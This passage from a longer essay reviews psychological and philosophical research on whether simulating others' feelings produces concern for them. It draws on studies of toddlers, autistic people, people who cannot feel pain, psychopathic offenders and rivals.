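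Virtual reality can replace some of the imagining. In *Building long-term empathy*, Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues (2018) had people either experience becoming homeless in virtual reality or read a story and imagine it happening to them. In the first study, which 117 people completed, the two groups reported similar amounts of empathy over the next eight weeks. But the virtual-reality group had more favourable and longer-lasting attitudes towards homeless people, and more of its members signed a petition on homeless people's behalf.

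A second study added a version of the task on an ordinary computer screen and a group that received only facts about homelessness. All three kinds of perspective-taking left people feeling more empathy than the facts did. This may not contradict McAuliffe's results, because reading a page of facts differs from hearing a person's story with no instructions, and may well make readers more detached. More people signed the petition after virtual reality than after either of the other perspective-taking tasks. The three groups reported the same amount of empathy, so reported empathy doesn't explain the difference. Signing a petition is also one of the least demanding ways to help. Herrera and colleagues also note that taking a rival's perspective can make people behave less ethically.

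Even when imagining another person's perspective affects people, it may not lead them to favour everything that is good for that person. Jenkins (2019), in *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, asked people whether it would be better for someone in agony after an accident to be rescued or to die immediately. Participants who had imagined what the victim could see, hear and feel leaned more towards death than those who had imagined watching from above. In another experiment, 203 participants favoured rescue less for a suffering friend than for a suffering stranger (4.0 against 4.6 on a scale where 7 meant rescue). People leaned more towards rescue when the injuries had left the victim unconscious.

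You could call this mercy, as some participants did. But a person's life is part of her welfare, and someone who attends mostly to her present pain may undervalue the rest. Hume thought weak sympathy had this fault, and that stronger sympathy would lead people to consider a person's whole future.

Jenkins also checked whether participants were only trying to spare themselves. Those who said they had felt the victim's pain, felt sorry or been uncomfortable leaned towards rescue, while those who rated the victim's pain as worse leaned towards death. This is hard to square with the idea that shared feeling is what moves people. Jenkins calls the pain ratings other-oriented emotion, but participants were asked how much pain the victim was in, so their answers look more like beliefs. The Vienna handgrip experiment found the reverse, but everyone there already knew how much the shocks hurt. Jenkins's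 participants had to judge for themselves how bad the victim's future would be, so their beliefs could make more of a difference.

### Does practice or skill make people kinder?

People may need more practice than they get from an instruction that takes a minute to read. About 330 adults took part in the ReSource trial, which Tania Singer led in Germany. Two groups of about 80 people each trained for nine months, spending three months on each of three modules. They practised attention in one module, compassion and gratitude in the Affect module, and observing their own thoughts and working out other people's in the Perspective module. Another group did only the Affect module, and about 90 people did no training.

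Anne Böckler and colleagues reported in 2018 that people behaved more altruistically, for instance by giving away more money, after the Affect module, in which they practised warmth for three months, but not after the Perspective module. A separate analysis of the trial found that people got better at mindreading after the Perspective module, so they had learned to understand others better without becoming more generous. The trial was much larger than the earlier training study by Klimecki and Singer. But people who sign up for nine months of meditation are not typical, and after three months of compassion exercises, participants know that the researchers hope they will donate more.

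Children who are better at mindreading tend to be a little kinder. In 2016, Kana Imuta and colleagues combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged two to twelve and found a correlation of 0.19 between mindreading and behaviour such as helping, comforting and sharing. Differences in mindreading would therefore account for less than 4 per cent of the differences in kindness. Mindreading may not cause even that small difference, since children who talk well and play with others a lot might become better at both. A weak correlation is roughly what you would expect if children can use mindreading for both kind and unkind ends. A child has to notice that her brother wants the red cup before she can choose to give it to him, but she can also use that knowledge to hide it from him.

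### Did anybody actually simulate?

If you were in the imagine-other group listening to Carol, you could follow the instructions in two ways. You could picture the bedroom, the plaster and the pile of unread textbooks until you felt some of her worry. Or you could reason that people who miss a month of lectures usually fear they will fail, so Carol, who has missed a month, is probably afraid. Either way, you would have thought hard about how she feels, and you would tick the same boxes afterwards. The experimenters check only whether you report concern, so their results don't show which method you used.

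The remain-objective instructions don't separate simulating from theorizing either. They tell people not to imagine what Carol has been through or think about how she feels as a result, so people who would have theorized about her feelings have to stop too. The instructions may work by turning people's attention to something else, or by suggesting that feelings are out of place here. Concern drops by half a standard deviation when people stop attending to someone's feelings, whichever method they would have used.

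Comparing people who imagine themselves in someone's situation with people who imagine how that person feels comes closer to testing whether simulation produces concern. Someone who imagines herself with two broken legs almost certainly draws on her own reactions. If simulation were especially good at making people care, imagine-self instructions should produce the most concern, but on average they produce about as much as imagine-other instructions, or very slightly less. They do seem to add distress. Batson found this in 1997, and Jauniaux and colleagues describe a later experiment by Buffone's group in which participants read about someone's hardship and then recorded a video to help them. Those who had imagined themselves in the situation reported more distress than those who had thought about the other person's feelings, and their bodies reacted more as if to a threat. They had the real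 feeling that the argument from simulation to caring relies on, but more of it was about themselves.

A simulation theorist can fairly reply that, in Gordon's version of the theory, you imagine being Carol, with her plans and worries, rather than being yourself with broken legs. That is arguably what imagine-other instructions ask for. The theorist can add that people with no instructions were probably simulating already, so being asked to do it changed nothing. McAuliffe and colleagues allow that seeing someone suffer may automatically set off a matching emotion, as de Waal would say, or that people may routinely make an effort to take the sufferer's perspective without being asked. They cite evidence that people respond with less empathy when their minds are busy with another task, which favours the second explanation. But working out Carol's fears from general knowledge also takes effort,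 so this evidence doesn't show that people are simulating.

Looking for mistakes like that of the cook who underrates a colleague's burn, and checking whether people's concern goes wrong in the same way, might be more revealing. Herrera and colleagues mention an experiment that fits, although it had a different purpose. Researchers blindfolded sighted people to show them what it is like to be blind. A few minutes in a blindfold can teach people what it is like to lose their sight suddenly, with no practice, but this is a poor guide to the life of somebody who has been blind for twenty years. The participants came away with more concern for blind people and stronger stereotypes about them.

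## Can someone care about others without simulating them?

Since nobody can tell whether Carol's listeners were simulating her, it would help to find people who can't simulate someone else, or can't do it well, and see whether they care. Researchers have looked at toddlers, autistic people and people who have never felt pain.

Shaun Nichols relied on the first two groups in a 2001 paper and in his 2004 book *Sentimental Rules*. He argued that you can want to help someone without being able to imagine their perspective. You only need to recognise that they are in distress and to have a mechanism that responds to this with feeling.

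### A mechanism for concern

Nichols starts from real cases. At twelve months, a girl called Sarah fetched a cup for a crying friend. At fifteen months, a boy called Michael brought a crying friend his own teddy bear and security blanket. For adults, Nichols uses a 1974 experiment by Clark and Word, in which participants who were leaving walked past a room where a man cried out and then seemed to lose consciousness from an electric shock. Everyone offered to help when he was clear of the equipment, and over 90 per cent did even when he was still touching it and might have given them a shock.

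These people could have escaped any distress they had caught from the man by walking on down the corridor, but they would still have believed that he was hurt. Nichols concludes that this belief moved them to help. He also imagines aliens who don't believe that humans have minds but feel bad when they hear us moan. They might act to stop the moaning, but it would be odd to call them altruists. So he thinks that altruism needs some mindreading, if only the thought that someone is in distress.

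Nichols also thinks concern requires no more than a belief that someone is in distress, which puts him at odds with Goldman and Batson. Batson's participants helped more after they had imagined the other person's feelings, but imagining someone's feelings also makes you think about her distress for longer and in more detail. If beliefs about distress trigger concern, that would explain the extra helping equally well. Across Batson's studies, nearly a third of the people in the low-empathy groups also helped. Nichols suggests that the women who took Elaine's place because she seemed similar to them did so because they liked her more.

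Nichols calls the missing part the Concern Mechanism. It takes in a belief such as "John is getting a painful shock" and produces a feeling that motivates you to help John. (Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has more recently proposed a similar circuit.) Nichols suspects that the mechanism is fast and that you can't switch it off at will, much as you can't stop seeing a visual illusion. He would rather not feel concerned when his daughter has an injection, because she might notice and become more anxious, but he expects to feel concerned anyway. He admits that he has only anecdotes to support this.

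Nichols doesn't settle what the feeling is. It might be sympathy, a distinct emotion that resembles nothing the other person feels. In one study, preschoolers watched a film about injured children and could then pack crayons for children in hospital or play with attractive toys. Those whose hearts slowed during the film, which researchers take as a sign of sympathy, helped more. Alternatively, believing that someone is sad might simply make you sad. In a study of adults, a sad face predicted helping better than a sympathetic one did.

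The choice matters for the argument from simulation to caring. If the mechanism produces sympathy, people can care without sharing anyone's feelings. If it produces sadness about sadness, they still share the feeling, and Nichols has only changed how they come to feel it, to something like the order Hume described. In teaching notes on the book from UMass Boston (2012), the philosopher Lawrence Blum objects that this second-hand distress isn't altruistic and shouldn't count as concern. That seems right, because a selfish person who expected to go on feeling bad would also stay and help. Blum also complains that Nichols sometimes uses "altruism" for a motive and more often for any helpful behaviour, which makes this difference easy to miss.

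### Toddlers who offer their own blankets

Nichols's main evidence against perspective-taking accounts of concern is that children start comforting people long before they do well on tests of mindreading. In the best-known test, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out, and his mother moves it to a cupboard. Children under four usually say that Maxi will look in the cupboard. When Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues trained mothers to record how their children reacted to other people's distress, children of 13 to 15 months showed concern on 8 or 9 per cent of occasions, and children of about two on about a quarter. By that age, the children who showed more concern also did more comforting.

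Newer studies suggest that concern begins earlier still. In *Early empathy development*, Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025) followed 44 infants in rural Uganda and 49 in and around York. An adult pretended to hurt herself, for instance with a toy hammer, and either acted as if it hurt or stayed neutral. At nine months, some infants in both places already looked concerned, and a few had begun to comfort the adult, which the researchers had not expected at that age. Comforting was more common at 18 months.

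Vreden and colleagues also describe an Israeli study in which the share of children who comforted someone rose from 14 per cent at 12 months to 41 per cent at 18 months. A Canadian study found no comforting at 18 or 24 months, perhaps because the adult acted hurt for only ten seconds.

This makes it even less likely that concern depends on sophisticated perspective-taking. But it is also harder to reconcile with Nichols's account, which requires these infants to recognise distress and not merely catch it. Vreden and colleagues acknowledge that a worried face at nine months may be contagion. Toddlers provide better evidence, since 18-month-olds have responded with concern to someone who had been hurt but showed no distress for them to catch.

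This evidence may not count against simulation. A child who fails the Maxi test has trouble with false beliefs, but simulating a crying friend doesn't require attributing any to her. A toddler who offers a sad adult her own doll assumes that the adult shares her tastes, which is the mistake simulation theorists expect. Nichols replies that the toddler needs to know only what eases her own distress. He adds that she can't have confused the adult's distress with her own, or she would have kept the doll. He also notes that children begin to pretend at about 18 months but don't seem to use their imagination to understand other minds until well after that.

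That is a good argument against deliberate imagining, but it doesn't apply to Goldman's low-level simulation, which is automatic and might well be possible for a nine-month-old.

The toddlers' motives are also uncertain. In an exchange published by the National Humanities Center (2009), Batson told Felix Warneken, who with Michael Tomasello ran some of the best experiments on early helping, that they had not systematically ruled out selfish explanations. Batson thought much of children's helping probably doesn't come from empathy. In that case, he said, it either isn't altruistic or shows that altruism has another source.

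### Helping because there is a reason to

Another possible source of concern is that when children see what somebody is trying to do, they also see a reason to help. If you drop a pen and strain to reach it, a child of 14 to 18 months will often hand it to you. You may not be upset, in which case she has no distress to catch, simulate or recognise.

Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, think that young children explain people's actions without modelling their minds. Suppose Max takes an umbrella. An adult might say that he wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will keep him dry. You could also say that getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella prevents it. Roessler and Perner think that young children give the second kind of explanation, which mentions only the rain, the umbrella and what is good or bad for Max.

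They cite in support an experiment in which infants watched an adult switch on a light with her head. When the adult's hands were busy holding a blanket around herself, the infants tended to use their own hands. When her hands were free, they tended to use their heads too, as if she must have had a good reason. A child uses the same kind of thinking to work out why the adult acted as she did and what to do herself.

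On this account, understanding an action already inclines you to help. If staying dry would be good for Max, that is a reason for him to take an umbrella and a reason for you to lend him yours. Roessler and Perner contrast this with the usual view, on which a child needs to understand minds and, separately, to want to help. They remark that a theory of mind would suit a manipulator better, because it would let her predict people without giving her reasons to cooperate.

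Roessler and Perner's view resembles Gordon's idea of shared inputs, so it also implies that you would see your chess opponent's victory as good. They more or less accept this for young children. They cite one of their own experiments, which suggests that young children struggle to make sense of an action whose goal they don't find desirable themselves. They think this is why young children don't understand competitive games.

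The weak point in Roessler and Perner's account is the step from "good for Max" to "good". If Max is a burglar walking to your house in the rain, you may see that an umbrella would be good for him without seeing any reason to lend him one. Roessler and Perner say that the step is part of valuing a person, and that we do value people. But valuing Max in this way is very close to caring about him, so they explain how concern leads to help better than they explain where concern comes from.

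They also admit that a child may see a reason to help but be too distracted to act on it. People may also get less help because their actions make no sense to us, and simulation has the same fault.

If they are right, the theory-theory is wrong about young children, but simulation theory isn't obviously wrong. Thinking about other people's actions with your own practical reasoning is roughly what Heal means by simulation, though it doesn't involve copying a feeling.

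### Concern in autistic people

Nichols's other main evidence comes from autistic children, many of whom fail tests like Maxi's long after other children of the same mental age pass them. In 1992, Marian Sigman and her colleagues had parents sit next to their child and pretend to hit a finger with a toy hammer. Autistic children were much less likely to pay attention to this than children with Down's syndrome or typically developing children, but they offered comfort as often. In 1999, James Blair found that autistic children's bodies reacted normally to pictures of distressed faces. Nichols took these results to show that autistic children have trouble with perspective-taking but not with concern, and he thought psychopaths have trouble with concern but not with perspective-taking.

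This evidence was never very strong. Few children in any of Sigman's groups offered comfort, so her team could easily have missed a difference between the groups. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) also questions Blair's result. He cites a 2007 study in which autistic participants scored lower than others on several measures of empathy but higher on personal distress, so perhaps the pictures upset Blair's participants without making them think that anyone was suffering. Nichols's account requires that they did think this, because the mechanism he proposes responds to beliefs about distress.

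Later researchers have measured distress and concern separately, and their results are more mixed than Nichols's account suggests. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* reports that several studies find autistic people less good at working out others' perspectives, but that studies of shared feeling have had conflicting results. In *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires to 713 Chinese students. Those with more autistic traits reported more personal distress (a correlation of 0.28) and slightly less concern (−0.13). Autistic traits therefore accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in concern, though the students weren't a clinical sample and might not resemble people diagnosed with autism.

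Part of the apparent effect of autism on empathy may come from alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing your own feelings. About half of autistic people have it, compared with around one in twenty people in general. Some studies find that autistic people are as empathic as anyone else once researchers account for alexithymia, while others find that a difference remains.

On Goldman's account, you recognise a simulated feeling in yourself before you attribute it to someone else. If concern depended on that, people with alexithymia, who have trouble telling what they are feeling, should be less concerned about others. Wang and colleagues found that students who had trouble identifying their feelings reported more distress (0.36) but about as much concern as everyone else (−0.02). This fits Gordon's version of simulation better, since it doesn't require people to inspect their own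 states. However, the evidence depends on these students reporting their feelings accurately, despite their trouble identifying them.

One recent study is more favourable to simulation. In *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, 34 autistic people and 33 others read short descriptions of emotional situations and imagined themselves, a friend or a stranger in them. The autistic group scored lower on judging the other person's feelings and on responding to them. They also reacted less when they imagined themselves in the situation, which statistically accounted for part or all of both differences. That is what you would expect if people use their own reactions to understand and share other people's. But the researchers scored answers against the average person's, so someone who felt strongly but in an unusual way might also have scored low. They also measured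 matching feelings rather than concern.

So Nichols probably overstated how closely autistic people's emotional responses resemble those of non-autistic people. He still seems right that people can find it hard to read minds without lacking concern, and the differences in concern that Wang and colleagues found are small.

### People who have never felt pain

Toddlers and autistic people may simulate badly, but they can presumably do it to some extent. People with congenital insensitivity to pain can't reproduce a pain they have never had. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues studied twelve such patients. According to The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the patients didn't grimace or pull away when the researchers pricked or pinched them, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

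Danziger's team first asked people born unable to feel pain to rate how much various things would hurt someone, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without an anaesthetic. Their ratings were no different from other people's. They were also about as likely as others to see pain in a face. Then they watched clips of accidents, including a woman falling forward on a treadmill and a gymnast falling from a bar, in which nobody's face or cries showed pain. They gave these clips lower and more variable pain ratings than other people did, and found them less upsetting.

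So people can learn what hurts, and recognise that someone is hurting, without ever having been in pain. But when they can judge only from the accident itself, they tend to underrate the pain, as the cook with heat-hardened hands did. This is some of the best evidence that other people draw on their own experience of pain in such cases. However, some patients judged the clips much as everyone else did, which suggests that people can make these judgments without drawing on their own pain.

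Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions also gave higher ratings, for both faces and accidents. In people who could feel pain, ratings weren't related to these scores. Danziger and colleagues suggest that emotional empathy can make up for not being able to feel pain. With only twelve patients, we can't be very confident in the pattern, but it suggests that they weren't just applying a theory of injuries.

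Danziger's team later scanned 13 patients and 13 other people while they watched injuries and faces in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that the insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex responded in both groups. In the patients, these regions can't have been replaying pain, so the researchers think the regions may respond to how bad the event is. More activity there went with more bodily arousal in the people who could feel pain, but not in the patients. In the patients alone, higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective.

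The patients don't clearly show that someone can care without simulating, because they may be simulating with a feeling other than pain. They have presumably felt fear, grief and rejection, and the researchers suggest that they may draw on this kind of suffering to understand pain. Danziger's team also didn't test whether the patients would help anyone. And not everyone with the condition finds empathy easy. In Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a man called Paul who has never felt pain says he finds it hard to show empathy to someone in pain.

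### Against empathy

Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom have both argued that people can be concerned for others without sharing their feelings, and would often do better that way. Prinz defines concern as a negative feeling that comes from recognising that someone is in need. If you watch a drug addict take another hit, sharing her feelings would make you euphoric, but concern would make you worry about her. He also doesn't think you have to simulate people to know what they feel, since we can credit bats with sonar without being able to imagine it.

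Bloom similarly points out in his 2016 book, also called *Against Empathy*, that it sounds strange to say you empathise with millions of malaria victims but normal to say you are concerned about them.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, object that Bloom doesn't explain where concern for others comes from. Bloom accepts that merely understanding that someone is in pain is morally neutral, since con men and torturers understand it too. Something must then turn the understanding into concern, and Persson and Savulescu think it is imagination. To empathise, in their sense, is to imagine being the other person and having her pain, which isn't the same as feeling it. Pain makes you want to be rid of it, and because an imagined pain is somewhat like a real one, imagining hers makes you want to rid her of it.

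This means giving up the premise that simulation produces a real feeling, but it explains one of Bloom's better observations, that people who console a victim look concerned rather than anguished. If they are only imagining the anguish, you wouldn't expect to see it on their faces.

Persson and Savulescu also point out that concern has much the same biases as empathy. People feel more concern for friends than for strangers, and more for one child than for a crowd. Persson and Savulescu think this is most likely because concern comes from empathy. The argument is fair, but people also think more often and in more detail about their friends, which would bias Nichols's Concern Mechanism in the same way.

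People also sometimes act too fast to imagine anything, as when you grab a pedestrian who is about to step in front of a bus. Persson and Savulescu reply that you may have acquired the habit by empathising with people in similar danger before. That may be right, but they also hold that people who have never felt pain can't empathise with someone in pain, which follows if empathy means imagining a pain like one you have had. Yet Danziger's patients, who have never felt pain, scored about the same as other people on emotional empathy. If these patients are also concerned about people in pain, their concern can't have come from a habit of imagining that pain.

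Much of the rest of this debate is about whether empathy makes people behave better. Betzler (2023), in *How the case against empathy overreaches*, argues that empathy's critics move too quickly from evidence that it is biased to conclusions about what role it should have. Zaki, in *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, attributes the bias to people's motives rather than their capacities, and thinks motivating them to empathise can overcome it. Both arguments could be right even if concern never requires empathy.

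### How little simulation would be enough?

Someone who thinks concern starts with simulation can argue that a little simulation is enough. When you see the kettle against your colleague's palm, the sight briefly triggers your own dislike of being hurt. That starts your concern, which then continues without further simulation. Toddlers and people who are bad at deliberate perspective-taking could do this, and even someone who has never felt pain could do it with some other bad feeling.

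People can also simulate someone whose reactions are unlike their own if they correct for the difference. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety scanned people who were asked to empathise with patients for whom surgery was painless but a soft touch hurt. Thinking about these patients' pain activated the same parts of the insula and cingulate cortex as thinking about ordinary pain. When a procedure would have hurt the observers but not the patient, the observers also used regions that help people tell themselves from others and control their responses. You would need this kind of correction for your colleague with the anaesthetised hand.

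But this makes the claim much harder to test. If the simulated feeling can be brief, unnoticed and of a different kind from the other person's, it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary bad feeling about the fact that she is hurt, which is all that Nichols's mechanism requires. The Vienna experiments with a fake painkiller come closest to a test, but they measured how unpleasant people found the other person's pain, which could reflect distress rather than concern.

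A defender could also make the narrower claim that simulation is how the mechanism first learns, in childhood, to respond to distress. The rats that reacted to another rat's shocks only after being shocked themselves fit this idea. If infants really are concerned at nine months, they must learn quickly, but most have had plenty of bumps and hunger by then. Danziger's patients suggest that this learning doesn't require physical pain. To show that it doesn't require any suffering of one's own, you would need to find someone who had never felt bad in any way and still cared about other people, and nobody has.

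## Can someone simulate others without caring about them?

A skilled torturer seems to understand pain very well, perhaps by imagining it, and to use that understanding to cause more of it. If simulating people's suffering made you care about them, you would expect people who are good at simulating suffering to be bad at torture.

The discussion notes *torturer story* quote Frans de Waal's remark that torture requires empathy too, because nobody can deliberately inflict pain without realising what is painful. The philosopher Max Scheler made a stronger version of this point early in the twentieth century. He distinguished brutal people, who don't notice what their victims feel, from cruel people, who grasp it vividly and enjoy it. Cruelty therefore requires an ability that people also use when they pity someone.

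The objection is that torturers simulate their victims, so simulating people isn't enough to make you care about them. One reply in the discussion notes is that torturers also need lungs, and that doesn't make lungs bad. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks empathy is wicked, but it doesn't answer the objection, because breathing isn't enough to make you care about people either.

### Is the torturer simulating at all?

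Someone who believes that simulation leads to caring could say that the torturer relies on general knowledge instead of simulation. To hurt your colleague, he only needs to know about burns and fear, which he could learn from a manual or from earlier victims. Danziger's patients learned what hurts without ever having felt pain, so a torturer could certainly learn a lot without simulating his victims' pain.

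This is harder to believe of a torturer who adapts to each victim, or of Scheler's cruel man, who wants to savour what the victim is going through. It also risks making the claim untestable. If you decide that a man must have been theorising because he didn't care, no torturer could count as evidence against it.

You could instead accept that the torturer simulates his victim, and say that something else determines whether this moves him to help or to hurt. He might hate the victim or enjoy having power over him. Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain has a setting like this, which treats someone as a friend or an enemy. This explains the torturer more naturally, but it is a large concession, because simulation would then tell him what the victim feels, and perhaps make him feel something strongly, without making him want the victim to be all right.

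The torturer may instead feel a twinge of the victim's pain and override it. In *Empathy and Interrogation*, Biss (2014) studied what two American interrogators wrote about their work during the Iraq war, which involved ordinary questioning, not torture. Biss found that they used several kinds of empathy, and argues that responding empathetically there seriously threatens moral integrity. An interrogator who wins a prisoner's trust by feeling with him, and then uses that trust against him, may well have to suppress some concern.

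These explanations make different predictions. If torturers theorise about a victim's pain, their own pain systems should respond very little to it. If they simulate the pain and enjoy it, their pain systems should respond while they feel pleasure. Researchers can't easily recruit torturers for brain scans, so the closest evidence comes from people with psychopathy.

### Offenders who can empathise when asked

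Psychopathy is a combination of traits that includes callousness, manipulativeness, shallow emotion and impulsiveness. Clinicians usually assess it with Robert Hare's checklist, which has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2. In the United States, a total of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) estimates that about 1 per cent of the general population and 15 to 25 per cent of prisoners reach that score.

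In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues in the Netherlands scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 people without it. Everyone watched short films in which one hand caressed another, hit it or pushed it away. They watched first without special instructions, then again while trying to feel with the people in the films. The experimenters also did similar things to the participants' own hands, to find out which brain regions responded when they experienced this themselves.

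Those regions responded less in the offenders than in the others during the first viewing. When everyone tried to feel with the people in the films, the difference became much smaller. Meffert and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy can share others' experiences fairly normally but do so less spontaneously.

This fits the view that simulation leads to caring, since it suggests that psychopathic people don't care because they seldom simulate. But Meffert's group measured brain responses, not concern or helping, so an offender might have followed the instruction perfectly and still been just as willing to harm the person in the film.

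A larger experiment was less encouraging. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, showed 121 male prisoners photographs of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door, and in harmless ones. In some blocks the prisoners imagined the situation happening to themselves, and in others to someone else.

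When the 37 men who scored 30 or more on Hare's psychopathy checklist imagined being hurt themselves, their anterior insula and part of their cingulate cortex were more active than in the 40 men with the lowest scores. When they imagined someone else being hurt, these regions were less active than in the low scorers, while the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards, was more active.

So these men could react to an imagined injury, but they didn't respond normally when they imagined it happening to somebody else. Decety and colleagues suggest that they may even have found the other person's pain pleasurable, which would make them like Scheler's cruel man. That is a lot to infer from activity in one region, especially as that activity correlated with callous and manipulative traits at only 0.21.

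The tasks also differed. Meffert's participants had to feel with people they could see interacting, while Decety's only had to imagine that an injury was happening to "someone else", which they could do without trying to feel anything. Decety's group also didn't test participants without instructions, so their experiment doesn't show whether imagining another person's pain brought the high scorers any closer to normal.

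### Too little simulation, or too little concern?

In an earlier experiment by Decety's group, prisoners with higher psychopathy scores had a stronger response in the insula when they saw people in pain. If psychopathic people rarely simulate unless asked to, they should have responded weakly. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* (2020) also describes weaker responses in some regions and stronger ones in others.

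Part of the confusion may come from combining different traits in one score. Psychonomic Society's *Watching your brain wince* describes research by Ana Seara-Cardoso and colleagues that separated them. People with more callous and manipulative traits responded less to others' pain, while people who were more impulsive and irresponsible responded more. Impulsive and irresponsible people are not generally thought of as considerate, so responding strongly to someone's pain evidently doesn't guarantee treating them well.

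The difference between imagining yourself and imagining someone else has also been found outside prisons. Branchadell, Poy and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, recorded a slow electrical response from the scalps of 100 female students while the students looked at pictures of injuries. This response reflects sustained attention to things that matter to the viewer. More callous students had a weaker response when they imagined a stranger being injured, but not when they imagined being injured themselves.

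Branchadell and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which participants concentrated either on how concerned they felt or on how much the injury would hurt. Callous people had a weaker response than others only when they concentrated on their concern. This sounds like the torturer, who can attend to his victim's pain without caring about it. But the callous participants also thought the injuries would hurt less, so they didn't understand the pain quite as well either.

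People with psychopathic traits may underrate other people's pain because their own pain bothers them less. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026), which summarises a review by Alshukri and colleagues, suggests that this may stop them from fully appreciating the harm they do. They would then be simulating others but wrongly assuming that pain bothers others as little as it bothers them, like the cook with heat-hardened hands. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Decety's high scorers responded strongly when they imagined being hurt themselves.

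### Counting dots from somebody else's position

Another kind of experiment, which doesn't involve pain, tests whether people take another's perspective automatically. In 2018, Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a figure in a room with dots on the walls. Participants can see all the dots, but the figure faces one wall and may see fewer. Most people take longer to report how many dots they see when the figure sees a different number, as if they couldn't help noticing its point of view.

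The figure's view slowed prisoners with higher psychopathy scores less when they reported what they saw themselves. But when these prisoners had to say what the figure saw, their own view interfered about as much as it did for other prisoners, so they seemed able to take the figure's perspective on purpose. Prisoners who showed less interference from the figure's view tended to have more assault charges.

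*Thinking about Others' Minds* (2020), which studies boys with conduct problems and callous traits, reports Drayton's suggestion that this pattern helps psychopathic people avoid registering the emotional effects of what they do. They could think about your perspective when they wanted your money, but not when you were upset about losing it. On this account, the torturer thinks about other people's pain only as much as he needs to, and has no special immunity to it.

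But people may not be taking the figure's perspective. Callie Jones's *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* notes that an arrow can have a similar effect, perhaps because both the figure and the arrow draw attention to one side of the room. If so, Drayton's prisoners may only have been good at ignoring something irrelevant. In *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task*, Rubio-Fernandez, Long and colleagues (2022) made the task easier and found no automatic perspective-taking in 90 children and 30 adults. They think the usual version produces the effect by straining people's memory and making them switch between perspectives.

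*Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars* (2025) concludes from such studies that mindreading and general attention probably both play a part, and that they are hard to separate. Jones knew of no other study of psychopathy that had used the task. Even if Drayton's result is right, noticing how many dots someone can see is very different from sharing their pain.

Psychopathic people are also probably worse at reading minds than the stereotype suggests. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits did worse on mindreading tasks. The link was stronger for callous and manipulative traits than for impulsive and antisocial ones. Chang and colleagues think that psychopathic people struggle to read others' feelings mainly in complicated tasks,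 such as following several characters through a fifteen-minute film.

Gillespie and Abu-Akel, in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, used such a film with 92 healthy adults and found that meaner people understood the characters better. However, their participants averaged 44 out of 57 on a meanness scale, while Branchadell's students averaged 9 on the Spanish version. Gillespie and Abu-Akel acknowledge that their averages are higher than in some other samples and cite one sample with similar scores, but it is still hard to believe that a group of mostly young women was this mean. If the answers on the meanness scale were scored backwards, the meaner participants actually understood the characters less well.

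There isn't much evidence that psychopathic people simulate others very well without caring about them. At least the callous ones seem to respond less to other people's pain, and some respond more when they try. This fits the idea that they simulate too little, but it doesn't show that this is why they don't care. If you don't care about somebody, you have little reason to imagine how she feels. To find out which comes first, you would have to get callous people to simulate others regularly for months and see whether they became kinder.

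### Cheats, rivals and strangers

Ordinary people can also be unmoved by someone's pain, or enjoy it. In 2006, Tania Singer's group had 32 men and women play a game for money with two actors, one who played fairly and one who exploited them. The participants then lay in a scanner while the actors seemed to get painful shocks. In both men and women, the insula and cingulate cortex responded to the fair player's pain. In men, these regions responded much less to the unfair player's pain, and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, became more active, especially in those who said they wanted revenge.

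In 2010, Grit Hein, Singer and colleagues tested whether such responses predict helping. Gamble, Henry and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *The role of external factors in affect-sharing and their neural bases*. Football fans watched another fan get shocks and could spare him by taking shocks themselves. They did this more often for a fan of their own team than for a rival fan. The more strongly a man's left anterior insula had responded to a fellow fan's pain, the more likely he was to help that fan.

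Fans whose insula responded more strongly to a fellow fan's pain were more likely to help him, as you would expect if shared pain leads to helping. But the insula's response to a rival's pain didn't predict whether the rival would get help. Fans with more activity in the nucleus accumbens helped the rival less, and they also tended to think worse of him.

The participants in these experiments already had some reason to take sides, but people can quickly begin to feel differently about strangers. In 1989, John Lanzetta and Basil Englis reported that people who expected to cooperate with someone tended to match his reactions to rewards and shocks, while those who expected to compete with him tended to react in the opposite way. In a 2014 experiment that Gamble and colleagues describe, Mina Cikara's group randomly assigned people to competing teams. Participants shared the other team's good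 and bad feelings less than their own team's, even after the competition had ended. Presenting the two teams as connected reduced this difference but didn't remove it.

Sometimes people don't respond to another person's pain even when they aren't competing. In 2010, Alessio Avenanti and colleagues repeated his needle experiment with Black and White hands. Observers' muscles reacted when the needle went into a hand of their own race but not a hand of the other race. Their muscles also reacted when it went into a violet hand, so a difference in skin color alone doesn't explain the missing reaction.

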